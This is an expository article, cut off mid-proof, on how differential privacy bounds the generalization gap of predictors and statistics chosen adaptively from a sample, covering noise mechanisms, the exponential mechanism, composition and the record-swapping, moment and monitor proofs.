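# How differential privacy limits the generalization gap of predictors and statistics chosen from a sample

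## Samples, populations and the definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a condition on randomized algorithms that take a set of records as input. An algorithm meets the condition if replacing any single record barely changes the probability of any output. Computer scientists introduced it in 2006 to protect the people whose records are in a database. It is also useful when privacy is not a concern, because an algorithm that meets the condition is unlikely to output a finding that fits the records far better than it fits the population they were drawn from.

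Findings of that kind are common, because most textbook guarantees in statistics assume that the analyst chose the question before seeing any data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) contrasts this assumption with ordinary practice, where people explore a dataset, pick the hypotheses that look promising and then test them on the same data.

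### The generalization gap

The *population* P is an unknown probability distribution over records, such as patients' charts or labelled photographs. The *sample* S = (x₁, …, xₙ) consists of n records drawn independently from P, and it is all the data the algorithm sees.

Take a function f that gives every record a value between 0 and 1. If the only values are 0 and 1, f is a *predicate*, such as "this patient smokes" or "this classifier mislabels this photograph". The *sample average* is

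f(S) = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n,

and the *population mean* f(P) is the expected value of f on a fresh record from P. The difference f(S) − f(P) is the *generalization gap*. With the mislabelling predicate, f(S) is the classifier's error rate on the photographs in the sample and f(P) is its error rate on new ones. An overfitted classifier is one for which the first number is much lower than the second.

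For a function fixed before anyone draws the sample, the gap is almost always small. Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[ |f(S) − f(P)| > τ ] ≤ 2·exp(−2τ²n).

With n = 10,000 and τ = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the bound is about 0.0007. So a poll of 10,000 randomly chosen people will almost never miss the true share of smokers by more than two percentage points.

The guarantee extends to many functions. For k functions, all fixed in advance, the probability that at least one has a gap above τ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, which is at most 2k·exp(−2τ²n). This is the *union bound*, which Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, identify with the Bonferroni correction of classical statistics. Because the bound grows linearly in k but shrinks exponentially in τ²n, the margin of error grows only like √(log k / n). With 10,000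 records and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.014 for one function, 0.023 for a thousand and 0.030 for a million.

This no longer holds when f depends on S. Suppose the population is continuous, so that any particular record has probability zero, and an algorithm takes S and outputs the predicate "this record is in the sample". Every record in S satisfies the predicate, so its sample average is 1, but a fresh record satisfies it with probability 0, so its population mean is 0. The gap is 1, the largest possible for a predicate, however large the sample is.

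Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each predicate the algorithm might have output. For any list T of n records fixed in advance, the predicate "this record is in T" has sample average 0 and population mean 0, with probability 1. But the algorithm chooses its predicate after seeing the sample, and it picks one whose sample average is far from its population mean. The union bound gives no useful bound either, because the algorithm has infinitely many predicates to pick from, one for each possible sample. Much the same happens with a finite population. If 10,000 records are drawn from a billion equally likely ones, the memorizing predicate has population mean at most 0.00001. It is then one of roughly e^125,000 predicates, while the exponential factor in the union bound is never smaller than e^−20,000, even at τ = 1.

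The algorithm can do this without direct access to the records. Smith (2017) notes in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* that two questions with exact answers are enough if the low-order digits of the first answer encode the sample.

A classical remedy in learning theory is to restrict the set of functions the analyst can choose from. If the set is simple enough, as measured for instance by its VC dimension (the largest number of records that it can label in every possible way), then all the functions' sample averages are close to their population means at once, however the analyst chooses among them. Differential privacy instead limits how much the choice can depend on any one record, without restricting the set of functions.

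### The definition

Two samples are *neighbouring* if they have the same length and differ in one record. A randomized algorithm A is *(ε, δ)-differentially private* if, for every pair of neighbouring samples S and S′ and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O] + δ.

The left side is the probability that A, run on S, gives an output in O. The right side is e^ε times the probability of the same event when A runs on the neighbouring sample S′, plus δ. Both samples are fixed, and the only randomness is in A's coin flips. The inequality doesn't depend on the population P, so it must hold even when the replaced record is one that P would never produce. It must also hold with S and S′ swapped, so replacing one record can't make the event much more or much less likely.

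For small ε, the factor e^ε is close to 1 + ε. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an event with probability 0.20 on one sample has probability at most 0.221 on any neighbouring sample. At ε = 1, the upper bound is 0.544.

Differential privacy is *pure* when δ = 0 and *approximate* when δ > 0. In *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure, such as publishing the entire dataset. δ has to be much smaller than 1/n, which Vadhan illustrates with an algorithm that, with probability 1/2, publishes one record picked at random. Replacing a record affects the output only if the algorithm publishes that record, which happens with probability 1/(2n). The algorithm therefore satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/(2n), even though it exposes someone's record half the time.

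Dropping ε and requiring a smaller δ would not give a useful definition. Any sample can be turned into any other by replacing its records one at a time, and over n replacements the probability of an event shifts by at most nδ. With δ well below 1/n, the algorithm would therefore behave almost identically on every sample and learn almost nothing. The multiplicative factor allows the algorithm to learn. For the same reason, though, ε must not be much smaller than 1/n.

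Changing one record at a time also shows how protection weakens for groups. If two samples differ in k records, pure differential privacy allows probabilities to differ by a factor of up to e^(kε). Approximate differential privacy also allows an additive difference of at most k·e^(kε)·δ, so the bound becomes trivial once k exceeds roughly ln(1/δ)/ε.

The memorizing algorithm fails the definition badly. Let O contain only the predicate built from S. On S the algorithm outputs that predicate with probability 1, and on a neighbour that swaps in a new record it outputs a different one, so the inequality reads 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. No δ below 1 will do. The argument applies to any deterministic algorithm whose output ever changes, and so, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, observe, a private algorithm has to be random unless it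 ignores its data. (Their version of the definition treats two datasets as neighbours if one has an extra record. Replacing a record is then a removal plus an addition, which at most doubles ε.)

### Gaussian noise and the exponential mechanism

The simplest way to make an average private is to add noise. The amount of noise depends on the statistic's *sensitivity* Δ, the most its value can change when one record changes. For the average of a function with values in [0,1] over a sample of n records, Δ = 1/n.

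Suppose the algorithm releases f(S) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. On two neighbouring samples its outputs follow two bell curves of the same width, with centres at most Δ apart. The logarithm of the ratio of their heights at the released value is the *privacy loss*, a measure of how strongly that value points to S rather than S′. If the centres are exactly Δ apart and the value comes from the first curve, a short calculation shows that the loss is itself normally distributed, with mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. It is usually small, but a normal variable has no upper limit, so Gaussian noise never gives pure differential privacy. The parameter δ pays for the tail. A standard choice that suffices for ε below 1 is

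σ = (Δ/ε)·√(2·ln(1.25/δ)).

For n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is about 0.0053. Sampling alone gives the sample average of a predicate a standard deviation of up to 0.005 around the population mean, so the noise added for privacy is about as large as the sampling error. At ε = 0.5, the added noise is a fifth as large.

An analyst who needs δ = 0 can instead add Laplace noise, whose density at z is proportional to exp(−ε|z|/Δ). Shifting this density by Δ changes its value at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, even in the tails.

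Noise of this kind is no help when the output is a choice, for example the best of a thousand candidate predicates. Nobody can add 0.003 to a predicate. The *exponential mechanism*, due to McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, handles this case. Each option h gets a score, s(S, h), that measures how good it is on the sample. The mechanism then picks option h with probability proportional to

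exp( ε·s(S, h) / (2Δ) ),

where Δ is now the most that any option's score can move when one record changes. Better options are exponentially more likely, but every option keeps some chance.

*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) states the mechanism in this form and proves that it is (ε, 0)-differentially private. When one record changes, the exponent for each option moves by at most ε/2, so its weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each weight is divided by the total weight to give a probability, and the total also changes by at most the same factor. Each option's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is why the formula contains a 2. Lecture notes from the University of Washington point out that any purely private algorithm is in a sense an exponential mechanism, with the logarithm of its own output probability as the score.

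The mechanism's behavior depends heavily on the number of records, n. Let the score be the sample average, so that Δ = 1/n, and compare two predicates with sample averages 0.60 and 0.55 at ε = 0.1. With 1,000 records, the mechanism is about 12 times as likely to choose the better one. With 10,000 records, the factor is about 70 billion, so it almost always chooses the better one. If the averages differed by only 0.001, the factor would be about 1.6 even with 10,000 records, and a difference that small could easily be due to sampling error.

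For a finite set of options there is a guarantee on how much score the randomness costs. As *Faster Differentially Private Top-k Selection* (2024) gives it, with probability at least 1 − β the selected option falls short of the best by no more than

(2Δ/ε)·ln(number of options / β).

With 1,000 predicates, 10,000 records, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.02. A program can implement the mechanism by adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) to each scaled score and selecting the predicate with the largest result.

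### Post-processing and composition

Two properties make the definition useful to an analyst over a long investigation. The first is *post-processing*, which means that if A is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then so is any computation applied to A's output, provided it doesn't use the data again. To see why, let g be a deterministic function. Then g(A(S)) lands in O exactly when A(S) lands in the set of outputs that g sends into O, and the definition's inequality holds for every set of outputs. A randomized g is a random mixture of deterministic functions, so the inequality still holds after averaging over them.

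This also applies to human analysts. Suppose an analyst reads a private output and then proposes a new predicate. If the private output was the analyst's only contact with the sample, the predicate is itself the output of a differentially private algorithm, whatever reasoning the analyst used. Dwork and colleagues base their analysis on this step, treating the analyst and the answering algorithm as a single private algorithm that takes in a sample and outputs a function.

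The second property, *composition*, covers repeated use of the same sample. Steinke (2022) calls it the most important property of differential privacy. If k algorithms are run on the same data with independent randomness, and each is (ε, δ)-differentially private, their privacy losses add up to at most (kε, kδ)-differential privacy for the whole collection.

The worst case is too pessimistic, though. Some outputs will point towards S and others towards S′, and the losses partly cancel. Vadhan shows that the average loss of a purely ε-private step, for ε up to 1, is at most 2ε², much less than the maximum of ε. The sum of k losses then behaves like a random walk with steps of size at most ε and a slight upward drift. Except with probability δ′, it stays below

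ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + 2kε².

As long as k is below 1/ε², the total ε grows in proportion to √k instead of k, provided the analyst accepts an additional δ′, whose value they can choose. If each step has its own δ, the total δ is kδ + δ′. For a thousand steps with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, the simple rule gives a total ε of 10, which is a very weak guarantee. The refined rule with δ′ = 10⁻⁶ gives about 1.9. The refined rule also holds when the analyst chooses each step after seeing the outputs of the earlier ones.

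With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation σ needed to keep the total privacy loss fixed grows as the square root of the number of answers, k. Each answer's privacy loss is a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ, so the k losses sum to a normal variable with mean kρ and variance 2kρ. Since ρ is proportional to 1/σ², multiplying σ by √k gives the total the same distribution as the loss from one answer at the original σ. For example, releasing a hundred private averages requires ten times as much noise in each as releasing one.

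### Older notions of stability

The idea that a learner generalizes if no single record has much effect on it is older than differential privacy. Devroye and Wagner worked on it in the 1970s, and Bousquet and Elisseeff gave a well-known version in 2002. These conditions typically require that replacing one training record changes the learned predictor's loss only slightly. That is enough to limit the predictor's generalization gap, but not the gap of other predictors or statistics that someone later chooses using it.

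An artificial example shows this weakness. Suppose each record consists of a 0/1 label and a long identifying number, and a learner with n = 1,000 records predicts every label by one constant, c. The first three decimals of c are the average of the labels, and the thousands of decimals after them encode the identifying numbers of everyone in the sample. Replacing a record moves c by less than 0.002, so it changes the squared error on any record by at most about 0.004. This learner is very stable by the older standard, and its predictions generalize. But anyone who receives c can read the identifying numbers from it and write down the memorizing predicate, which has a gap of 1.

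Differential privacy rules this learner out because c takes one value with certainty on S and another with certainty on its neighbour. Making the learner private would require noise on the scale of c's sensitivity, which would hide the digits that hold the code. A post-processor can amplify a tiny difference between two outputs, but it can't make two probability distributions easier to tell apart. Smith gives this as the reason for placing the condition on distributions, since in an adaptive analysis the analyst becomes part of the algorithm, and stability at each stage has to survive whatever the analyst does next. Stability measured by other distances between distributions, such as total variation, also survives post-processing, but Bassily and colleagues get weaker guarantees from it, which allow large gaps with higher probability than differential privacy does.

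### From privacy to generalization

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim showed that someone given sufficiently many, sufficiently accurate statistics can reconstruct almost an entire database. In response, Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined differential privacy in 2006 and showed how to match noise to sensitivity. They first called the property "indistinguishability", and Dwork and colleagues credit the present name to Michael Schroeder. According to Bassily and colleagues, McSherry had linked the property to generalization by 2008 at the latest, though the idea circulated mostly by word of mouth. *Differential Privacy for Measure Concentration* (McSherry, 2014) explained the link for a clustering problem, where an algorithm projects data points onto a subspace computed from those same points. If one point is left out, the subspace is independent of it, so a bad projection of that point is unlikely.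 If the point is put back and the computation is private, the probability of a bad projection rises by a factor of at most e^ε. McSherry concluded that, for learning in general, a private learning process means "you did not overfit your data (much)". Experts already knew a version for averages, in which the expected gap is at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Later in 2014, Dwork and colleagues proved that the gap is unlikely to be large, as well as being small on average, and applied the result to long series of adaptively chosen questions, while Hardt and Ullman showed that any efficient method can answer only a limited number of such questions. In 2015 Bassily and colleagues found a simpler proof that tolerates a far larger δ and needs fewer records for the same accuracy, and they extended the result from averages to any statistic of low sensitivity.

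## Choosing one predicate from a large set: the average gap

Suppose each record describes a person by a million yes/no attributes, and in the population every attribute is an independent fair coin flip. An algorithm gets a sample of n = 1,000 records and must pick an attribute that many people in the sample have. It chooses among a million predicates of the form "this person has attribute j", all with population mean 1/2, so any excess of the chosen predicate's sample average over 1/2 is generalization gap.

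The sample average of any one predicate has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or about 0.0158. The largest of a million such averages typically lies about 4.9 standard deviations above 1/2. An algorithm that picks the largest will therefore report an attribute that about 577 of the 1,000 people have, so the gap is about 0.077.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a general inequality for selection of this kind. If every candidate statistic has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the average gap of the selected one is at most

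σ·√(2I),

where I is the mutual information between the choice and the values of the statistics, a measure of how strongly those values determine the choice. For an algorithm that picks the largest of m interchangeable candidates, I = ln m. That gives 0.083 for the million coin flips, slightly above the true figure, and the inequality gets closer to exact as m grows. The gap grows slowly with m, but it keeps growing. With vastly more than 2^1000 attributes, some attribute will belong to all 1,000 people, and the gap will be 1/2.

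### The record-swapping proof

Differential privacy gives a limit that doesn't depend on m. Let A be any (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that takes the sample S = (x₁, …, xₙ) and outputs a predicate f. Each expectation below is over the random draw of S and A's coin flips.

The sample average is a mean over records, so its expectation is a mean of n probabilities:

E[f(S)] = (1/n)·Σᵢ Pr[A(S) gives xᵢ the value 1].

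Take one term of the sum. The difficulty is that A saw xᵢ before it chose the predicate. So draw one extra record x′ from the population, and let S′ be the sample with x′ in place of xᵢ. S and S′ are neighbouring samples. For any fixed records, the predicates that give xᵢ the value 1 form a set of possible outputs, and the definition of privacy applies to that set:

Pr[A(S) gives xᵢ the value 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) gives xᵢ the value 1] + δ.

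The inequality holds for every choice of records, so it also holds on average over random ones.

On the right-hand side, A never sees xᵢ. It sees n independent records from P, and xᵢ is one more independent record from P. The same is true of x′ and the original sample S. In other words, the pair (xᵢ, S′) has exactly the same distribution as the pair (x′, S), so the two can trade places:

Pr[A(S′) gives xᵢ the value 1] = Pr[A(S) gives x′ the value 1] = E[f(P)].

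The last equality holds because x′ is a fresh record, and the chance that f holds on a fresh record is its population mean. Every one of the n terms has this same upper limit, so

E[f(S)] ≤ e^ε · E[f(P)] + δ.

The definition of privacy also holds with S and S′ swapped, and the same steps then give

E[f(P)] ≤ e^ε · E[f(S)] + δ.

Both expectations are at most 1. Subtracting the smaller from the larger therefore leaves at most e^ε − 1 + δ:

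| E[f(S)] − E[f(P)] | ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ.

Nikolov and Lucas (2018), in *Adaptive Data Analysis via DP*, prove the bound this way for predicates. Bassily and colleagues cover functions with values in [0,1] with one extra step, which writes the expected value of f(xᵢ) as the integral, over thresholds z from 0 to 1, of the probability that f(xᵢ) exceeds z. The privacy guarantee applies at each threshold, and the δ terms integrate to a single δ because the thresholds span an interval of length 1.

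The proof does not depend on the number of predicates. The same proof would work if A could choose among all possible functions, or if A knew the population exactly. It does require independent records, because otherwise we could not swap xᵢ and x′.

The sample size n doesn't appear in the bound either, so collecting more records while holding ε and δ fixed doesn't change e^ε − 1 + δ. More records help indirectly, because they let an algorithm make an equally sharp choice at a smaller ε.

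### The multiplicative form

The last step of the proof throws something away when it replaces an expectation by 1. If the averages are small, it is better to keep the inequality in its multiplicative form,

E[population mean] ≤ e^ε · E[sample average] + δ.

Let f be the predicate "this classifier mislabels this photograph", with an expected error rate of 0.01 on the sample, and take ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. The multiplicative form limits the expected error rate on new photographs to 0.0165. The additive form gives only 0.659, which is worse than guessing between two equally common labels. The reason for the difference is that privacy limits the *ratio* of two probabilities, and a small probability times 1.65 is still small. (Nikolov and Lucas point out that the same argument works for any loss between 0 and L, with δL in place of δ. That version matters for models trained with privacy.)

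A similar argument works when the averages are close to 1, because the averages of the complementary predicate 1 − f are then small. The complement can also help when the averages are in the middle. In the coin-flip problem, 1 − f has population mean 1/2, so with δ = 0 the multiplicative form gives 1/2 ≤ e^ε·(1 − E[f(S)]). The expected gap is therefore at most (1 − e^(−ε))/2, which is less than half of e^ε − 1.

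### The exponential mechanism on a million coin flips

The exponential mechanism, with the sample average as the score, is the natural private algorithm to compare with these limits. It picks each predicate with probability proportional to exp(εns/2), where s is the predicate's sample average.

The million sample averages form a bell curve with centre 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). Multiplying a normal density by exp(λs) gives another normal density, with the same width and its centre moved up by λ times the variance. Here λ = εn/2, so the expected gap is about

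(εn/2) · 1/(4n) = ε/8.

The exponential mechanism's expected gap has an exact formula, which gives a check on the algebra. In *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022) study a rule that picks options with probability proportional to exp(−γ × loss), possibly times a fixed prior weight. If the loss is 1 minus the score and the prior is uniform, this rule is the exponential mechanism with γ = εn/2. They prove that the rule's expected gap equals I_SKL/γ, where I_SKL is the symmetrized information between sample and choice. I_SKL is the sum of the mutual information, which is the KL divergence of the joint distribution from the product of the marginals, and the same divergence with the two distributions swapped. Both terms are nonnegative, so the expected gap is never negative.

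For the coin flips, selection raises the chosen predicate's average by t = ε√n/4 standard deviations. Two normal curves that far apart have a divergence of t²/2 in each direction, so I_SKL is about t² = ε²n/16, and dividing by γ gives ε/8 again. Russo and Zou's inequality also gives ε/8 when the mutual information I is t²/2. At ε = 0.05, I is 0.08 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), compared with 13.8 for an algorithm that picks the maximum.

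These calculations all assume a smooth bell curve, which a million predicates only approximate. At ε = 0.5, t is almost 4, so the mechanism concentrates around a point on the curve with only a few dozen predicates beyond it. For normally distributed scores, integration by parts gives a corrected expected gap of (ε/8)·(1 − c), where c is the probability that two independent runs on the same sample pick the same predicate. Numerical estimates put c at about 4% for ε = 0.5 and show that it is negligible for ε = 0.05.

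| Expected gap, n = 1,000, δ = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism, a million predicates | 0.006 | 0.060 |
| Limit (1 − e^(−ε))/2, using the population mean of 1/2 | 0.024 | 0.197 |
| Limit e^ε − 1 | 0.051 | 0.649 |
| Picking the maximum, without privacy | 0.077 | 0.077 |

The general bound holds comfortably, and at small ε it is about eight times too large. One factor of 2 comes from the population mean, which is 1/2 here, while the bound allows for a mean of 1. Another comes from the mechanism's privacy proof, which allows for a change in the total weight of all predicates, although with a million coin flips that total barely moves when one record changes. The last factor of 2 arises because swapping a record changes a predicate's weight only if the predicate has different values on the old and new records, and half of them don't.

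At ε = 0.5 the general bound of 0.649 is useless for this problem, because a predicate with population mean 1/2 cannot have a gap above 0.5. The bound falls below the 0.083 that holds without privacy only when ε is below about 0.08. Privacy helps much more when the set of predicates is enormous or nobody can list it in advance. As the number of coin-flip predicates grows without limit, the gap from picking the maximum climbs to 1/2, while the gap from the exponential mechanism stays near ε/8.

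Reducing the gap this way also makes it harder to find an attribute that really is more common than the others. Suppose one of the million attributes has a population mean of 0.6. Picking the maximum finds it more than nine times in ten, and the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.5 finds it roughly four times in five. At ε = 0.05, the mechanism's chance of finding it is about 12 in a million, hardly better than a random guess.

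Russo and Zou saw the same trade-off in a simulation where a rule had to report 100 signals from a set with 1,000 real ones among 100,000 false ones. When the real signals were strong, exponential weighting was nearly as accurate as taking the top scores and had much less bias. When they were of medium strength, it still had less bias but picked more false signals. When they were weak, both rules picked mostly false signals.

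### What the average leaves open

The bound is on the expected signed gap, so overshoots and undershoots can cancel. For example, an algorithm that flips a coin to pick either the largest or the smallest of the million sample averages has an expected gap of zero, yet every run misses by about 0.077. (The algorithm isn't private, but no one could tell that from its average gap alone.) Russo and Zou therefore treat the expected signed gap and the expected size of the gap separately. Even a predicate fixed in advance, whose expected signed gap is zero, misses its population mean by 0.013 on average at n = 1,000.

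*On-Average KL-Privacy and its equivalence to Generalization for Max-Entropy Mechanisms* (2016) notes that bounding the signed average gap is enough to prove consistency for methods that approximately minimize the loss on the sample, meaning that their expected population loss approaches the best available as the sample grows. The best predictor in the set has, on average, the same loss on the sample as on the population. The chosen predictor's sample loss is at most slightly higher than the best predictor's, and the bound on the average gap then limits its expected population loss. Positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average without affecting this argument, because consistency here concerns only the expected loss.

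An analyst who wants to trust one particular finding needs more. Cancellation is the easier problem to deal with, at least when the algorithm also releases an estimate a of the chosen predicate's sample average, and the pair (f, a) is private. Imagine an observer who knows the population and receives this pair. If a is at least f(P), the observer outputs f, and otherwise 1 − f. This is post-processing, so the result is still private and the average bound applies to it. But the flip has turned the undershoots into overshoots, apart from any error in a itself. Nikolov and Lucas use this trick, as do Bassily and colleagues, and it gives

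E|a − f(P)| ≤ E|a − f(S)| + e^ε − 1 + δ.

For instance, the algorithm could use ε = 0.05 to choose the predicate and another 0.05 to add Laplace noise to the estimate. With 1,000 records, the noise has an average size of 0.02. The total ε is 0.1, so the estimate is on average within 0.125 of the population mean.

A bound on the average gap also limits how often a run goes badly wrong. The standard tool is Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. If the average size of the gap is at most 0.05, then the gap exceeds 0.1 with probability at most one half. To be 95% sure that the gap is below 0.1, the analyst needs an average of 0.005, and to be 99.9% sure, an average of 0.0001. Since the bound on the average is roughly ε, going from 95% to 99.9% means making ε fifty times smaller. The exponential mechanism's sharpness depends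 on εn, so keeping it equally sharp takes fifty times as many records. For a predicate fixed in advance, the same increase in confidence takes only about twice as many records, by Hoeffding's inequality.

Dwork and colleagues make the same point more generally. With Markov's inequality, the required sample size grows polynomially in 1/β, where β is the allowed probability of failure, instead of logarithmically. They add that the approach can still be useful when the expected loss on the sample is small. With an expected sample error of 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the expected population error is at most 0.011, and by Markov's inequality the population error is below 0.23 with 95% probability. If the expected sample error is 0.3, the same calculation gives a bound above 6, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

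Without an estimate to fix the sign, the signed gap can be negative, so even Markov's inequality does not apply. Nissim and Stemmer (2015) show in *On the Generalization Properties of Differential Privacy* that the average bound still implies that, for a single sample, the overshoot is at most 4ε + δ with probability at least ε. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, this guarantees an overshoot of no more than 0.2 in at least 5% of runs, and nothing about the other 95%. The guarantee is this weak because rare, large undershoots can offset frequent overshoots in the average. For example, an overshoot of 0.1 in 95% of runs and an undershoot of 0.9 in the rest average to 0.05, just within the limit of 0.051.

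A bound on the mean gap is not enough to rule out such patterns. One approach is to bound max-information, which measures how much likelier any event can become because the output depends on the sample. Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) derive explicit bounds on an approximate version of max-information for every (ε, δ)-private algorithm in *From Privacy to Generalization*. Nissim and Stemmer instead derive a high-probability bound by applying the bound on the mean to a second private algorithm, which runs the first on many separate samples and searches for a result with a large gap.

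## One privately chosen predicate: from an average bound to a high-probability bound

Let A be any (ε, δ)-private algorithm that takes a sample of n records and outputs one predicate f. The average signed gap of f is at most about ε. Two proof methods, which appeared within half a year of each other, also bound the probability of a large gap in a single run. The older one works well when δ = 0 but poorly when δ > 0. The newer one works for ordinary values of δ but gives larger constants.

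### The moment method

Dwork and colleagues use the moments of the sample average. The k-th moment of a random quantity is the expected value of its k-th power. For large k, this moment depends mostly on the quantity's largest values, so a bound on a high moment limits how often the quantity is large.

The k-th power of a predicate's sample average, f(S)^k, is the probability that k records drawn at random from the sample, with replacement, all satisfy f. The record-swapping proof therefore also works with k records in place of one.

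Fix a predicate ψ that A might output, and look only at the runs in which A does output it. Replace the k picked records with fresh ones from the population before A sees the sample. The new sample differs from the old one in at most k records, so with δ = 0 the probability of any event changes by a factor of at most e^(kε). After the replacement, A's choice no longer depends on the picked records. Averaging over all ways to pick them gives

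E[ f(S)^k | f = ψ ] ≤ e^(kε) · E[ ψ(S\*)^k ],

where S\* is a fresh sample of n records that A never saw.

Now suppose that ψ has population mean p. Applying Markov's inequality to the k-th power gives

Pr[ f(S) ≥ p + τ | f = ψ ] ≤ e^(kε) · E[ ψ(S\*)^k ] / (p + τ)^k.

On a fresh sample, the average of ψ is close to p, and its k-th moment is close to p^k as long as k is well below √n. The right-hand side is then about

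( e^ε · p / (p + τ) )^k.

If the expression in brackets is below 1, raising it to a higher power shrinks the bound. With p = 0.5, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the expression equals 0.876, and its 50th power is 0.0013. With 5,000 records, the fluctuations of the fresh average raise this value to about 0.0017. Unlike with the average gap, ε can stay fixed as k grows.

There is a limit to how large k can be. High moments of the fresh average also pick up its own rare large values, and only more records make those rarer. With k = 4·ln(4/β)/τ, Dwork and colleagues arrive at the following theorem for δ = 0. If ε ≤ τ/2 and

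n ≥ 12·ln(4/β)/τ²,

then Pr[ |f(S) − f(P)| > τ ] ≤ β. The bound on undershoots comes from repeating the argument for 1 − f.

The number of records needed grows only logarithmically in 1/β, as it does for a predicate fixed in advance, but with a larger constant. For a gap of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 records for a fixed predicate, while this theorem requires about 21,000 for a privately chosen one, with ε = 0.025. The same paper contains a second proof, for pure privacy (δ = 0), which bounds how much a private choice can raise the probability of any unlikely event. This proof lowers the requirement to about 1,800 records, roughly 2.4 times the number for a fixed predicate, and allows ε = 0.048.

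### What goes wrong when δ is positive

The proof has a separate step for each predicate ψ that A might output. When δ > 0, swapping k records also adds a term of at least δ to the bound on the probability that A outputs ψ and the picked records satisfy it. Conditioning on the output ψ then requires dividing this bound by the probability that A outputs ψ. If A chooses among billions of predicates, that probability can be far smaller than δ, which makes the bound useless.

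Dwork and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing only the approximate population mean of the predicate, which is all Markov's inequality requires. They split the range from 0 to 1 into about 1/τ intervals of length τ and consider separately the runs in which f(P) falls into each one. They ignore the intervals that f(P) falls into with probability below about βτ/4, since together these add at most about β/4 to the failure probability. For every other interval, dividing by its probability multiplies the δ term by at most about 4/(βτ), which is harmless.

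Markov's inequality then does the damage. It divides everything by (p + τ)^k, including the δ term. Here k is about 4p·ln(4/β)/τ, so for a population mean near 0.4, say, (p + τ)^k is exponentially small in 1/τ, and δ has to be smaller still. The resulting theorem requires ε ≤ τ/4, n ≥ 48·ln(4/β)/τ² and

δ = exp( −4·ln(8/β)/τ ).

With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, that is a δ of about 10⁻⁸⁸.

This is manageable for someone designing an algorithm from scratch, because the standard deviation of Gaussian noise grows only with the square root of ln(1/δ). Reducing δ from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁸ makes it about three times as large. But the theorem gives no guarantee at this τ and β for an existing algorithm with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

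### The average bound for many samples

The newer method considers the output predicates of many runs together. Suppose that a run of A has a large gap with some small probability β. Among about 1/β runs, each on a new sample, at least one will probably have a large gap. If a private algorithm could find such a run and output its predicate, the *expected* gap of its output would be large, which the average bound rules out.

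To make this work, the average bound has to cover an algorithm that sees many samples and picks one of them. Let B be an algorithm that receives m independent samples S₁, …, S_m, each with n records. It outputs a predicate f and the number j of one of the samples. Suppose that B is (ε, δ)-private with respect to all the data together, so that replacing any one of the mn records has only a small effect. Bassily and colleagues show that

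| E[f(S_j)] − E[f(P)] | ≤ e^ε − 1 + mδ.

The proof follows the one for a single sample. Write x_{ℓ,i} for the i-th record of sample ℓ. Then

E[f(S_j)] = (1/n)·Σᵢ Σ_ℓ Pr[ B picks sample ℓ, and f gives x_{ℓ,i} the value 1 ].

Swap x_{ℓ,i} for a fresh record x′. By privacy, and because the two records can then trade places, each probability in the double sum is at most

e^ε · Pr[ B picks sample ℓ, and f gives x′ the value 1 ] + δ.

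For a fixed i, we sum over the m samples. B picks exactly one sample, so the m probabilities add up to the probability that f gives x′ the value 1, which is E[f(P)]. The factor e^ε is common to all m terms, so it multiplies this total once, but each term adds its own δ. The sum is therefore at most e^ε·E[f(P)] + mδ. The other direction works the same way.

So running more copies increases the δ term in the bound but not the ε term. Bassily and colleagues point out that if stability were measured by total variation, where a single number bounds the change in every probability, the whole bound would grow in proportion to m. Reducing δ also requires much less additional noise than reducing ε by the same factor. Lowering δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² makes Gaussian noise about 1.4 times as wide, whereas dividing ε by a million makes it a million times as wide.

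### The monitor proof

The algorithm that searches for the bad run is called a *monitor*. *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Smith and colleagues, March 2015) introduced it for a long exchange between an analyst and an answering algorithm. The paper's monitor picked out the least accurate answer in a single exchange, which showed only that all the answers are accurate with some constant probability. To get a higher probability, the researchers had to change the answering algorithm so that it split its sample into parts and threw a part away whenever a checking procedure caught a wrong answer.

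A month later Nissim and Stemmer moved the repetition from the algorithm to the proof, so their result covers every private algorithm that outputs a predicate. The two groups then merged their papers. The proof below is from the merged paper, restricted to predicates, with constants worked out for that case.

Assume that ε < 1/3, that δ < ε/4, and that

n ≥ (1/ε²)·ln(4ε/δ).

Suppose, for contradiction, that A outputs a predicate with a gap of 12ε or more, in either direction, with probability at least δ/ε.

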